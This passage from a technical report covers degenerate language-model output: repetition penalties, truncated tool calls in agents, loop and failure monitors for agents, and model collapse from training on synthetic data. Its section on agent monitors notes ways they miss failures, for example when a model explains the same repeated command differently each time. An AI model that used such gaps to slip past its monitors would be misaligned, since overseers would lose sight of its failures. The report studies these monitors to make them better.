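A strong penalty can also turn a loop into a fault that is harder to detect. In the Rust test by Lazaridis and colleagues, at least 20 of the 30 programs written with a penalty of 1.30 contained invented names or broken syntax, but a check for exact repetition flagged only one. The penalty changed ordinary English too, turning "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus". The larger 31B model wrote undamaged code at the same penalty, though the test used only one programming task.

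Even the weaker penalty, 1.15, had this masking effect on lists. In 48 runs of the 31B model, exact loops fell from 24 to 4, but loops with changing numbers rose from 2 to 9, and runs in which the model corrected itself until it reached the cap rose from 6 to 17. An operator who counted only exact loops would have overestimated the improvement, because the number of runs that finished normally rose only from 16 to 18. The 26B model benefited more, with 29 finished runs instead of 14.

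### The blind spot in DRY

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", is a more selective penalty that many people use when they run models on their own computers. It penalizes a token only if the token would extend a passage that has already appeared word for word. With the default settings, the penalty for extending a match of *M* tokens is:

penalty = 0.8 × 1.75^(M − 2), for matches of at least two tokens

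DRY's penalty is 0.8 for a two-token match and about 70 for a ten-token match, which makes a long exact copy practically impossible. To protect formatting, DRY does not count matches across line breaks, colons, quotation marks or asterisks, and it never penalizes these marks.

Chen and Wang found that this exception protects loops in structured data. In a repeated JSON record such as {"name": "Volans"}, quotation marks and colons interrupt the text every few tokens, which keeps the match short. The penalty cannot exceed 4.3 if the longest uninterrupted stretch has six tokens, but it can reach 13.1 if the stretch has eight. In their tests, 61% of locked passages with six-token stretches stayed locked under DRY, compared with 0.2% of those with eight-token stretches.

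On 360 structured outputs per model, DRY reduced loops that ran to the cap from 59 to 31 for Qwen3-4B and from 54 to 32 for Llama-3.1-8B. In free-generation tests, none of the loops that remained with DRY had an uninterrupted stretch longer than seven tokens. DRY therefore works worst on structured formats, which are the ones automated pipelines use most.

Removing the exception would stop these loops, but it roughly halved the share of valid JSON. Chen and Wang instead added a second penalty that counts how often the same token has followed the same 24 tokens, including any punctuation. The penalty triples with each further recurrence. With both penalties, no output from the five models they tested looped until it reached the cap.

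DRY itself worsens performance on other tasks. It lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because derivations reuse the same expressions. When a user asked for exact repetition, the success rate fell from over 90% to about 10%. Using the new penalty alone restored normal accuracy in mathematics and left only one of 1,800 structured outputs looping to the cap. It still interfered with copying, though less than DRY did. In 160 copying attempts per model, the two models succeeded 126 and 120 times without a penalty, 76 and 62 times with the new one, and 29 and 17 times with DRY.

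A pipeline could limit this damage by generating each response without a penalty and adding one only when it retries after an alarm. With a 5% false-alarm rate, 95% of healthy responses would avoid the penalty. The remaining 5% would probably include many tables, logs and copied passages, which are the most likely to set off a repetition alarm and to be damaged by the penalty.

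## Malformed tool calls and stuck agents

Malformed output does harm sooner in an agent than in stored text, because software acts on it as soon as the model writes it. An agent is a language model that works in steps. At each step it can write a tool call, which is a request to use a program that searches the web, edits a file or runs a command. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input for the next step.

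A tool call names a tool and gives its arguments, usually as JSON. Some pipelines ask for the final answer as JSON, which developers call structured output. Both depend on correct syntax, and many services enforce it with constrained decoding.

Before each token, a constrained decoder works out which tokens could come next in a valid object. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the probabilities of the valid ones to add up to 100%. Suppose the model has just written `"quantity": 1200` and gives 50% to the word "sheets", 30% to a comma and 20% to a closing brace. The word would break the JSON, so the decoder removes it, which leaves 60% for the comma and 40% for the brace. The decoder also blocks the end-of-sequence token until the object is complete.

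This guarantees only that the text so far could still become a valid object. If the output reaches the token cap before the object is complete, generation stops partway through it.

### How half a record becomes a wrong record

Take an order for 1,200 packs of paper:

`{"item": "paper", "quantity": 1200, "ship_to": ["Leeds", "York"]}`

A strict parser raises an error if any of this is missing. A lenient parser closes the open quotation marks and brackets and returns a record:

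| Last characters before the cap | Record after repair |
|---|---|
| `"quantity": 12` | 12 packs, no destination |
| `"ship_to": ["Leeds"` | 1,200 packs, all to Leeds |
| `"ship_to": ["Leeds", "Yo` | 1,200 packs, to Leeds and "Yo" |

A check for required fields would catch only the first record, because the other two have every field. The number can break in the middle because some tokenizers split it into several tokens.

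Other software throws the fragment away and substitutes an empty object. A support reply in *Tool Call Didn't Pass Parameters Properly* traces one such case at Vapi, a company that hosts voice assistants. A customer had capped output at 250 tokens, which had to cover both the spoken reply and a tool call with nine arguments. The cap cut off the call before its closing braces, Vapi's software read it as `{}`, and the customer's server rejected it. In *fix: increase Anthropic max_tokens and warn on truncation*, efecnc (2026) explains that the code in another agent project never read the finish reason and passed empty arguments to the tools. An empty object is usually safer than a repaired one because most tools reject it, but a tool whose arguments are all optional would run with its default settings.

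### Loops and cuts inside valid syntax

Constrained decoding does not prevent loops, because repeated text and records are still valid JSON. It may make a loop harder to escape, since the model cannot end its output while a bracket is open. A schema that limits the length of strings and lists would stop the loop earlier if the decoder enforces those limits.

Users of Google's Gemini models have reported both kinds of failure. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash gets stuck in infinite token repetition*, a developer describes duplicated tokens and JSON fragments that continue until the output reaches the token cap, often leaving the JSON malformed. In *Gemini Batch API invalid JSON when finish_reason is MAX_TOKENS*, another developer describes output that ended before the JSON structure closed, even though the request included a schema and a cap of 8,192 tokens. These user reports show that the failures occur,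 but not how often.

A third report, *Truncated Response Issue with Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview*, describes a truncation that is harder to detect. The JSON parsed, but the text in one field stopped mid-sentence. The finish reason was "STOP", and the user said the output, at about 2,000 tokens, was not near its limit. When the user regenerated it, the text stopped in roughly the same place. Parsing the JSON and checking the finish reason can't detect this, but checking how the field ends could.

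When each input should produce one record, counting the records helps detect missing output. In *Gemini API returned truncated JSON response for a paid request*, a user sent 500 rows and could recover only 163 from the reply. A parser that repaired the truncated JSON would have returned a valid but much shorter table.

If the token cap cuts a tool call short, Anthropic's guide advises repeating the request with a higher cap. The guide lists a separate finish reason for responses that fill the model's context window, so code that checks only for "max_tokens" would miss them. For plain text, the guide's sample code asks the model to continue where it stopped. After three tries, the code returns whatever it has, even if the last try also reached the cap, so a pipeline that copies it also needs to check the last finish reason.

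Changing the format can help where the developer controls it, as the olmOCR team found when it replaced JSON with YAML.

### The half-written file

The tianpan.co blog post *Your stop_reason Is Lying* describes an agent whose file-writing call reached the token cap. The tool wrote part of the file and raised no error, so the agent treated the write as successful. Its subagents, which handle parts of a job, did twenty hours of work based on the damaged file before anyone noticed. The finish reason was correctly "max_tokens", but the agent software never acted on it.

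This account is second-hand. The post doesn't name the product or the company, or link the incident to any of the bug reports in its source list. The twenty hours may also be the combined time of several subagents working in parallel.

*fix: detect and protect against truncated tool call output* (sundapeng, 2026) describes two ways that Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba's Qwen team, could fail when the output cap cut off a tool call. If a repair library closed the JSON, the tool wrote an incomplete file without a warning. If the JSON failed validation instead, the error didn't mention the cap, so the model tried to write the same oversized file again.

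Some model services also reported "stop" for a truncated response, so any check that relies on the finish reason would miss the truncation. The Qwen Code fix therefore tracks the JSON as it arrives. If the output ends inside a string or with a bracket still open, the software changes the finish reason to "length". It then rejects a file write or edit and tells the model to split the content into smaller parts.

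BitFun, another agent program, keeps the partial file. *feat(ai-adapters,agentic): recover Write tool args truncated by max_tokens* (nonoqing, 2026) describes how the software closes the truncated JSON, writes what it has, and warns the agent to continue with another call. This avoids wasting the tokens already generated, but the file stays incomplete if the agent ignores the warning or runs out of steps.

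The two projects treat other tools differently. Sundapeng's change rejects only writes and edits, on the grounds that other tools "fail safely at worst". BitFun does not run any truncated shell command. This restriction seems justified, because a truncated command can still be valid but have a different effect. If `rm -r reports/2019` loses its last five characters, it deletes the reports for every year.

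Neither project's check detects a file that the model itself ended too early, because the call would be complete JSON with a normal finish reason. If the file is code, compiling it or running its tests would find many such cases.

### Agents that repeat the same step

A truncated call can also start a loop across steps. In *FileManagement ToolKit's file write doesn't work with claude sonnet 3.7 & 4*, a user reports that an agent trying to save a file of about 4 kilobytes kept calling the tool without the text argument until the program reached its step limit. Someone replying on the forum blamed truncated arguments. Each call was short and well formed, so a check would miss the fault unless it looked at the sequence of calls.

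OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector* describes the check built into OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. It looks at events since the last user message for five patterns:

| Pattern | Repeats needed |
|---|---|
| Same action with the same result | 4 |
| Same action with an error | 3 |
| Agent messages in a row without meaningful progress | 3 |
| Two actions, with their results, alternating | 6 cycles |
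| Context window errors | Repeated errors, number not given |

The detector is on by default. When it finds a pattern, it marks the conversation as stuck, and the software can stop the agent or take corrective action.

The detector treats two actions as the same if the tool, the content of the action and the thought the model wrote with it all match. It ignores identifiers and usage figures. It could therefore miss a model that runs the same command four times but explains it differently each time. It could also miss a repeated command whose output includes the current time, or a repeated file write that the cap cuts off at a different point on each attempt.

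Another gap appears when a model issues several actions in one response. The contributor CLFutureX pointed out that the detector's matching assumed one action and one result at a time, and added a method that groups events by the response they came from.

Legitimate repetition causes false alarms here too. An agent that checks four times whether a long build has finished may run the same command and get "still running" each time. OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* says OpenClaw's guard is off by default because strict settings can block legitimate repeated calls. OpenRouter's *Doom-Loop Detection* describes a similar option, also off by default, that watches for repeated tool calls and repeated text. A detector that asks a user for permission doesn't help in an unattended pipeline, because no one is there to answer and the agent would wait indefinitely.

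Exact repetition may be only a small part of the problem. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) measured how agents behaved after researchers introduced faults into their tools. When a tool was missing, 29.3% of runs reached the step limit. In 12.5% of runs, the agent then called one tool at least three times in a row, but in only 1.1% did it also repeat the same arguments. A detector that requires identical calls would therefore miss most of the runs that reached the limit. A detector that counts any three calls to the same tool would catch more of them, but it would also flag an agent that sensibly opens three different files.

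### Predicting that a run will fail

Broader alarms estimate whether a run is going wrong in any way, not only by repeating itself. They face the same problem as alarms on loops in text, since failing runs are usually longer. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) show how well a simple rule can score by using such regularities. In one common test, a monitor must name the step at which failure became unavoidable. A rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. Its accuracy fell to near chance on failures whose decisive step the researchers could confirm by replaying the run. A monitor's score on this test therefore means little unless it is higher than the rule's.

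In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small recurrent network to update its estimate of the risk of failure after every step. The training data showed only whether each run had succeeded, so nobody had to label individual steps. With the threshold set to allow alarms on about 10% of successful runs, the monitor flagged 56% to 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. Two older methods also caught most failures on three of the four benchmarks, but their alarms came just before the run ended. In one example, PrefixGuard raised an alarm at step 13 of a run that failed at step 20.

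A 10% false-alarm rate is easier to tolerate here than in a search for text loops, because agents fail much more often than models loop. Huang and colleagues examined 359 runs on retail tasks, of which 94 failed. A monitor that caught three quarters of those failures and flagged 10% of the successes would raise about 71 correct alarms and 27 false ones. But the training and test runs came from the same benchmarks, and the researchers have not measured performance on unseen tasks or agents.

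A failure monitor calibrated on one model may not work on another. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) built monitors that learn only from healthy runs and flag departures from them. A monitor calibrated on one small model and moved to another, with the same tasks and tools, separated failing runs from healthy ones no better than chance and flagged 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrated on the second model, it reached an AUROC of 0.885. Operators who change a pipeline's model would therefore need to collect new healthy runs and recalibrate the monitor before relying on its alarms.

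Dubey mostly tested faults he had introduced deliberately. Across nine sets of runs, his main monitor detected 48% to 100% of loops but only 5% to 50% of cases where a tool returned malformed JSON. The agent often carried on normally after receiving bad data, so there was little unusual behaviour to detect. When he added measurements of the tool results, such as whether they began as valid JSON, detection of malformed JSON rose to 90%.

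### Simple checks and a second attempt

Fixed rules did better than the learned monitor on some failures. Dubey's tasks required totals, so a program could recompute each total from the tool results the agent had received. On the same runs, this check caught 60% of failures and flagged none of the 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and flagged 11 of the healthy runs. Adding a rule that checked whether the agent had made every required call raised the rate to 96%. Such rules need no calibration, but someone has to know in advance what the task requires.

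An even simpler rule flagged runs whose last step was empty or only a tool call. In a small test, it caught all seven runs that had stopped silently before finishing. According to Anthropic's guide, this can happen when software adds text after every tool result, because the model may continue the pattern by ending its turn with an empty reply. The finish reason is then "end_turn", the same as for a complete answer.

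Dubey also tested what to do after an alarm. He restarted 55 failed runs from the last step at which the agent had gathered facts. Restarting alone recovered 16% of them. Also telling the model which check had failed, without any figures, raised this to 45%. A more detailed message, which in 26 cases contained the correct total, recovered only 36%, so the benefit did not come from giving the model the answer.

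In a separate test of 25 runs, another attempt did not fix loops or broken tools, because the same tool returned the same result. The alarm was still useful for ending runs early, and looping agents stopped at step 10 instead of step 30.

### Swearing as a sign of trouble

A model's reasoning can also show that it is stuck. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) reports on a November study by Vals, a company that evaluates AI models. Vals searched the transcripts of 102 models for one strong swear word, its variants and a few milder outbursts. Runs that contained swearing succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 39% of all runs. Connor Frank, who wrote the Vals report, told *The Economist* that models swear when they are stuck. Nearly all the swearing was in the reasoning rather than the final answer.

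Swearing can be a useful signal of failure even if it doesn't contribute to it. Frank suspects that labs are training models on harder tasks, where the models reach more dead ends, and hard tasks could explain both the swearing and the low success rate.

An alarm triggered by swearing would miss most failures. Of the 102 models, 88 never swore. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro swore most often, in just over 8% of its transcripts. If the overall success rates applied to that model, the alarm would catch about 12% of its failed runs and flag 2% or 3% of its successful ones. The alarm would also need access to the reasoning, which some services do not provide. A developer could easily train a model to stop swearing without preventing it from getting stuck.

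### How a summary carries a failure forward

Long runs eventually fill the context window, so many agents replace their older history with a model-written summary. If a truncated call writes half a configuration file and the tool reports success, the summary might list the file as finished. The original call, which would show that the text was cut off, is no longer in the model's input, and later steps rely on the summary.

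A summary can also lose the evidence that something went wrong. tianpan.co's *Silent Tool Truncation* (2026) describes users of the agent framework LangGraph whose summarizer silently dropped tool results. LangGraph requires each tool call to have a matching result, so the agent either crashed or took a confused next step, and the error appeared far from its cause. If the summary had dropped both the call and the result, nothing would have crashed, and an agent that had already failed at something three times could have tried it again with no record of those failures.

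Keeping the full history causes a different problem when a large write fails. *[Stability][BUG-003] Large write_file failures amplify token usage* (2026), a bug report for ByteDance's agent framework DeerFlow, describes error handling that copied the failed file text back into the conversation. In two successive log entries, the model's output stopped at 8,192 tokens, while its input grew from 29,324 tokens to 46,564. The increase is more than twice the length of one output, so the history may have gained the failed text twice. Those copies could also make the model more likely to repeat the text, as with Whisper's prompts from earlier windows.

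Software can avoid both problems by keeping a short record of each tool call outside the summary, with the finish reason, any error and the size of the file on disk. Even if the summary listed the configuration file as finished, the record would show that the call that wrote it had reached the token cap.

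## What happens to models trained on degenerate text

A failure can pass to the next step of a run through an agent's summary, and to the next model through training, because scanned pages, translated reasoning traces and machine-written summaries all end up in training sets. Discussions of this risk often merge two claims. One is that individual broken texts, such as a page with 1,490 copies of the fox sentence, teach a model to write broken text. The other is that a model trained repeatedly on model output loses the ability to write less common kinds of text, even if every text it trains on is well formed. Researchers call this loss model collapse.

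The claims need different evidence and remedies. A loop check can remove the fox page but can't restore a topic that the models have stopped writing about.

### Repetition in ordinary training text

In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) tested whether repetition in training text makes models loop. They took five collections, including Wikipedia articles, legal texts and scientific papers, and sorted the texts in each by a repetition score based on repeated word pairs. They split each sorted collection into six parts of equal length and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on the more repetitive parts wrote more repetitive text under greedy decoding. Their output had repetition scores more than ten times as high as the training text.

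This correlation doesn't establish a cause, since repetitive documents may also differ in subject and style. Li and colleagues therefore trained models on complete collections and changed only what the models could see. Their method, repetition dropout, randomly hides phrases that occur more than once in a passage, so the model has to predict the next word without looking back at them. As a control, they hid the same number of randomly chosen words. The table shows the repetition score of the models' output, counting four-word sequences:

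| Training text | Ordinary training | Random words hidden | Repeated phrases hidden | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 32.6% | 22.7% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Legal texts | 42.2% | 27.8% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Web pages | 67.9% | 52.3% | 11.1% | 0.6% |

This is strong evidence that models learn to loop by learning to use repetition in their training text. But the repetition in these collections was mostly healthy, so this isn't evidence about broken text. Li and colleagues examined 300 repeated word pairs from Wikipedia and found that almost half served a grammatical purpose, while about a quarter repeated the subject of the article. When they hid the earlier mention of a subject word, the model found the later one noticeably harder to predict. Copying such words is useful, and preventing the model from learning to do it made its predictions worse, raising perplexity on real Wikipedia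 text from 22.0 to 28.3.

Li and colleagues also argue that other remedies for looping work because they penalize repetition in the training data, but their evidence for this is weaker. One existing method penalizes every word that has already appeared in a passage. When they limited the penalty to repeated words, which made up 19% of the training text, the repetition score for word pairs in the output fell from 47.1% to 17.5%. But penalizing an equally large random selection of earlier words lowered the score to 23.0%, which is about four fifths of that improvement.

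A test on a larger model is consistent with the main result but harder to interpret. Llama 2 7B scored 47.8% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning it on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with a score of 5.5%, lowered this to 15.1%, while fine-tuning it on examples built from Wikipedia, with a score of 10.3%, raised it to 54.1%. The two sets differ in much more than repetition, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of repetition from the effect of learning to answer instructions.

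### Copies across the corpus

A training set can also repeat whole documents. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In one series, 90% of the training text appeared once, and the other 10% consisted of repeats of a small sample. When that sample was 0.1% of the total and appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed about as well as a model half its size.

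Repeating text a few times did little damage, and so did repeating it very many times. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the damage peaks when the model can just about memorize the repeated text, because memorizing it then takes up much of the model's capacity. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) measured the effect of repeating an entire dataset. The models kept learning something from the repeated text, but the harm from overfitting grew faster than the number of repeats, especially for large models with little unique data.

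Repeated training data hurt the models' ability to copy text the most. To test copying, Hernandez and colleagues gave their models the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* 11 times in a row and measured how well they predicted it. When repeats made up 3% of the training tokens, at the most harmful number of repeats, some models copied only as well as a model a third of their size. Their predictions of ordinary text worsened by at most as much as if the models had been 15% smaller. The induction heads thought to do this copying also worked less well.

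Repeating words within a document seems to strengthen a model's tendency to copy from earlier text, while duplicating documents across a corpus seems to weaken it. Looking back at an earlier mention helps the model predict a word that recurs within an article, but it helps less when the model has memorized the document and can predict the text without looking back.

A faulty pipeline can produce both kinds of repetition. An OCR model that writes the fox sentence 1,490 times for one page creates a loop, and one that writes it once for each of ten thousand blank pages creates duplicates. Removing duplicate documents, a routine step in building a corpus, would catch the single sentences but leave the looped page. The single sentences would probably do little harm anyway, because they would make up about a millionth of a 100-billion-token corpus, compared with at least 3% in these experiments.

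### What a loop adds to training

Loops take up a larger share of a corpus's tokens than of its pages, because most of them run to the token cap. Reflection's published error rates for its scanned pages imply that about 0.55% of them loop. If a healthy page has 600 tokens and a looped one has 8,192, that 0.55% would contain 7% of the tokens. Reflection's detector finds 92% of the loops, and removing those would bring the share of tokens down to about 0.6%.

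Most looped tokens have little influence on a model that already copies well. For each token, standard training raises the model's score for the correct answer in proportion to 1 minus the probability the model gave it. A token with a probability of 0.4 therefore has a weight of 0.6, while a looped token with a probability of 0.999 has a weight of 0.001, so it takes 600 of these looped tokens to equal the first token's weight. Their small effect is still harmful, because it raises probabilities that are already high enough to keep a loop going. Looped tokens have more influence early in training, when the model gives them lower probabilities.

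Measuring the damage directly requires training the same model several times and varying only the share of looped texts. Pipis and colleagues did this with a path-finding puzzle and found that a few looping examples made it harder for the model to leave its own loops. A clean training set doesn't guarantee that a model won't loop, since their student models looped more than the teacher model.

Truncated text teaches a model to stop mid-sentence if the training program adds an end-of-sequence token after every text. Without that token, the model only misses the lost content. End-of-sequence tokens after truncated texts might be why Banerjee and colleagues' models left more summaries unfinished when trained on more synthetic data, but the models' training length limits or other causes could also be responsible.

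Broken text can even be useful if the training method treats it as a bad example, as Cardoso and colleagues did with looped transcriptions.

### What a census of models can decide

Li and colleagues trained their own models, which let them test a cause but limited them to a few similar designs. Vera Zúñiga's survey of 17 existing models covers more varied designs but can't test a cause. Each test starts with two random tokens. The model outputs the most probable next token, then is given only the last two tokens and repeats the step until the sequence settles into a pattern. For each model, the survey records how many of 96 starts end in a single token that repeats forever.

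Pythia and GPT-Neo, two model families trained on the same collection, The Pile, gave very different results. The share was 43% for Pythia-160M and 5% for the similar-sized GPT-Neo-125M, and the gap stayed wide at larger sizes. Yet most models in both families most often ended up at the same token, the line break. After one line break, Pythia tended to predict another, while GPT-Neo tended to predict a different token. The training text may determine which token a model drifts towards, but something else must determine whether it stays there. Vera Zúñiga does not identify the cause, which could be the training schedule, the order of the data or the tokenizer, among other things.

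Removing near-duplicates from The Pile made little difference to the share, which was 45.8% for a Pythia model trained on the original collection and 42.7% for its counterpart trained on the cleaned one. But the cleaned collection was smaller, so the second model was trained on about one and a half passes through it, which brought back some of the repetition.

These results count against the idea that training text and model size alone determine whether a model repeats itself, but a comparison of existing models cannot refute Li and colleagues' experiment. The results are also little evidence about loops in real pipelines, because a loop that starts after several pages of coherent text depends on much more than two tokens. When Vera Zúñiga gave the models the last 16 tokens instead of two, the share fell to zero in four of six models.

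### How rare cases disappear

Model collapse can happen even when none of the training texts are broken. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages. Models first lose rare cases, and later their output varies much less and bears little resemblance to the original data.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 documents is about a rare disease, and a model that has learned the proportions perfectly generates 1,000 documents to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. In that case, the successor never learns about the disease, and neither does any later model. If two documents mention it, the successor will generate text about it twice as often, but the next sample can still miss it. The chance that the disease has disappeared is 53% after two generations, 73% after five and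 84% after ten. A topic that appears in half the documents has almost no chance of disappearing within ten generations.

Real models also make errors in learning, and their samplers usually favour probable text, so rare cases can disappear faster than they would by chance alone.

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement for the whole training set, trained the next model on that, and so on. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real text, and later generations were 20 to 28 points worse. Their output became more predictable on the whole, but it also included some text that the first model would never have written. When every generation was also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

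The experiment used beam search, which often produces loops, so broken text may have contributed to the decline. To check this, the researchers reran it with a strong penalty on repetition, and the later models did even worse. This suggests that loops were not the main cause, but it isn't conclusive, because a strong penalty also damages healthy text.

### Keeping the original text

In these experiments, each generation of text replaced all or most of the previous one, but developers usually keep their old data. According to *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026), Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that keeping the real text and adding synthetic text to it prevents collapse.

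In the rare disease example, if the original 1,000 documents stay in the training set, the one about the disease stays too. In the worst case, ten generated batches of 1,000 documents all omit the disease, and its share falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 11,000. That is a serious loss, but later models can still learn about the disease.

Researchers disagree about how much real data is enough to prevent collapse. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) reports that a single data point from the outside world might be enough in all cases. One retained document can stop a topic from vanishing, but it doesn't guarantee that the model stays useful. In the code experiments described below, mixing in 5% verified data each round did not stop a steep decline.

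### Self-training on code

In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) tested whether filters can prevent collapse. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers trained the model on those. One filter checked for broken text, rejecting programs with fewer than 50 tokens or a repetition rate above 0.3. Another accepted only programs that compiled. A third had the model rate its own programs as good or bad and kept the top quarter.

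The table shows the percentage of programming problems that three of the models solved on the first attempt, before training and after five rounds. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are sets of short Python problems with automatic tests.

| Model and test | Before | No filter | Repetition and length | Compiles | Model's own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, HumanEval+ | 17.1 | 7.3 | 6.1 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
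| SantaCoder, MBPP+ | 29.4 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| StarCoder2-3B, HumanEval+ | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
| StarCoder2-3B, MBPP+ | 49.2 | 17.2 | 9.8 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, HumanEval+ | 37.2 | 4.3 | 8.5 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, MBPP+ | 58.2 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 12.7 | 7.1 |

Every score fell well below its starting point, and a fourth model, Code Llama-7B, declined too. Scores were higher with the repetition and length filter than without it in three of the six rows, and lower in the other three. These differences may be due to chance, because scores varied a lot between rounds. For example, Qwen's MBPP+ score with the filter was 7.9% after the second round, 16.7% after the fourth and 9.8% after the fifth.

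A filter for broken text could hardly have done better, since a program can be free of repetition and still compute the wrong answer. The compile filter had a similar weakness. In a sample of 500 programs written after ten rounds with it, only 11.4% ran without an error. Another 78.0% stopped because a library was missing, but the researchers' relaxed test of whether a program runs accepted these too, so 89.4% passed.

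Song and colleagues argue that a model should not select its own training data, and they support this with a proof for an extreme case. A program's share of the filtered data is proportional to the probability that the model writes it times the probability that the filter accepts it. If the filter accepts every program the model writes with the same probability, that probability cancels out, and training proceeds exactly as it would without a filter, however many programs the filter rejects.

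The results only partly support this concern. In the clearest case, the model's ratings of its programs rose while the programs got worse. Yet the filter used in that case also gave the best final HumanEval+ score for all three models in the table. A fourth filter kept the quarter of programs with the lowest perplexity, which adds the risk of keeping repetitive loops, because they have low perplexity.

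The test with 5% verified data added 250 fresh programs to each round. The model ended with 18% of its original score, compared with 25% for a similar run without the fresh programs and 36% for a run with neither fresh programs nor a filter. This does not contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues' results, because each round still replaced the previous round's programs instead of adding to them.

### When a filter removes rare cases

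A filter can itself cause some of the narrowing. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* cites a 2026 study by Qiao and colleagues, who found that biased selection of synthetic data can speed up collapse.

A loop check that wrongly flags tables causes this kind of biased selection. By the earlier estimate for scanned pages, van Strien's compression check may discard about 16% of healthy tables but only 1% of healthy pages overall. Suppose each generation of models writes tables at the same rate as in its training data, and the same filter cleans every generation's output. After ten generations, tables would have only about a fifth of their original share, even though the errors in any single run would look small and acceptable.

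### Ignoring what the model already predicts

Changing the training method can also slow collapse. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, September 2026) describes one such method, published in *npj Artificial Intelligence*. *ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the journal paper, reports that a fine-tuned model gives higher probabilities to its own text than to text it has not seen. The method, truncated cross-entropy, therefore skips every training token to which the model already gives a probability above a threshold, such as 0.9.

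A more realistic experiment kept some human text in the training data instead of replacing all of it. At each of six stages, the latest model rewrote all the earlier text, and the researchers added a new batch of human text. The human share fell from 100% to 50%, then 33%, and ended at about one sixth.

Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues report that models trained with a new method tolerate more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they collapse. They tested how well a one-billion-parameter Llama model remembered the first batch of text, and counted a score below 75% as failure, where guessing scores 50%. The model failed between the first and second rewrite with ordinary training, and after three with the new method. The figure therefore describes how many rounds of rewriting the model withstood, not what share of a corpus can safely be synthetic. The paper's conclusion gives the improvement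 as 1.7 times.

The benefit was smaller on broader tests. On Wikipedia text, the method raised the Llama model's average score by 1.9 points before any synthetic data was used and by 1.7 points after five rounds of it. For a Gemma model, the gains were 1.3 and 0.9 points. By this measure, the method improved training in general, but the models still declined as much as they did with ordinary training.

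The method might still help with text that loops, because tokens in an established loop usually have probabilities well above 0.9. Training would skip nearly all of them and learn only from the first copies. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues did not test this. The method would not help with truncated text, where the fault is a missing ending.

### Detecting machine-written text is a different task

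Keeping human text separate requires knowing which text is human. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose a score that estimates how much machine-written text a collection contains before anyone trains on it. It combines three measurements:

- how varied the vocabulary is
- how steeply the frequency of word sequences drops from common to rare ones
- how much three small language models disagree about the probability of each text, since they tend to agree more on machine-written text

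The score is the collection's distance from a sample of older human text, adjusted for correlations between the measurements.

One of the three measures, vocabulary, was enough to detect crude broken text. When Myakala and colleagues mixed clean sentences with repetitive templates in varying proportions, vocabulary alone ranked the mixtures with a rank correlation of 0.97, slightly better than the combined score's 0.93. Fluent text is harder to detect because it has a varied vocabulary and passes ordinary quality filters. With text from a small chat model, the combined score ranked a machine-written document above a human one 93% of the time, but each run included only 12 documents of each kind.

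This threshold needs as much care as the one for loop checks. When the researchers set it from only 15 documents, the score flagged 21% of clean legal, clinical and encyclopaedic samples instead of the intended 5%. When they used a separate set of 100 calibration documents, the rates for all subjects were between 4% and 7%. Most of these samples came from templates, and real documents vary more.

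Myakala and colleagues have not yet compared their score with established detectors such as Binoculars, or tested it on text from models trained on their own output, so it is unknown whether the score measures collapse or only machine authorship. In their training test, they found no harm for a filter to fix. They put eight invented facts in a collection that was 70% machine-written or template text, and a small model still learned seven or eight of them. When they removed the highest-scoring three quarters of the collection, the model learned only five or six, because the filter had started to remove the facts.

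A detector of machine-written text estimates where a text came from, and a check for degenerate output looks for damage. The likely results differ in both directions:

| Text | Loop check | Machine-text detector | Useful for training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good machine translation | Passes | Flags | Usually |
| Looped transcription of a book | Flags | May flag | No |
| Contract full of standard clauses | May flag | May flag | Yes |
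| Human article cut in half by a script | Passes | Passes | Only in part |

Repetition is also a poor sign of machine authorship, since ordinary machine text can be less compressible than human text.

A perfect detector of machine-written text would be useless as a quality filter for a corpus such as ReasonXL. It would flag all of the roughly ten million translated samples, which the builders already know a model translated, without showing which ones loop or break off. A pipeline can record that a text is machine-written when it saves the output, which is easier and more reliable than estimating it years later.

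## Evaluations and monitors that depend on model output

Models also grade other models' answers and monitor AI agents, because these systems produce more text than people can read. A degenerate output can be the text under review, such as a benchmark answer that breaks off before its conclusion, or the review itself, such as a grade that no program can parse. In both cases the software has to record something, and the record often looks like a normal result.

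### Benchmark answers that reach the token cap

A benchmark program extracts the final answer from each response and compares it with a key. As in reinforcement learning, a response that reaches the token cap usually contains no final answer, so the program marks it wrong.

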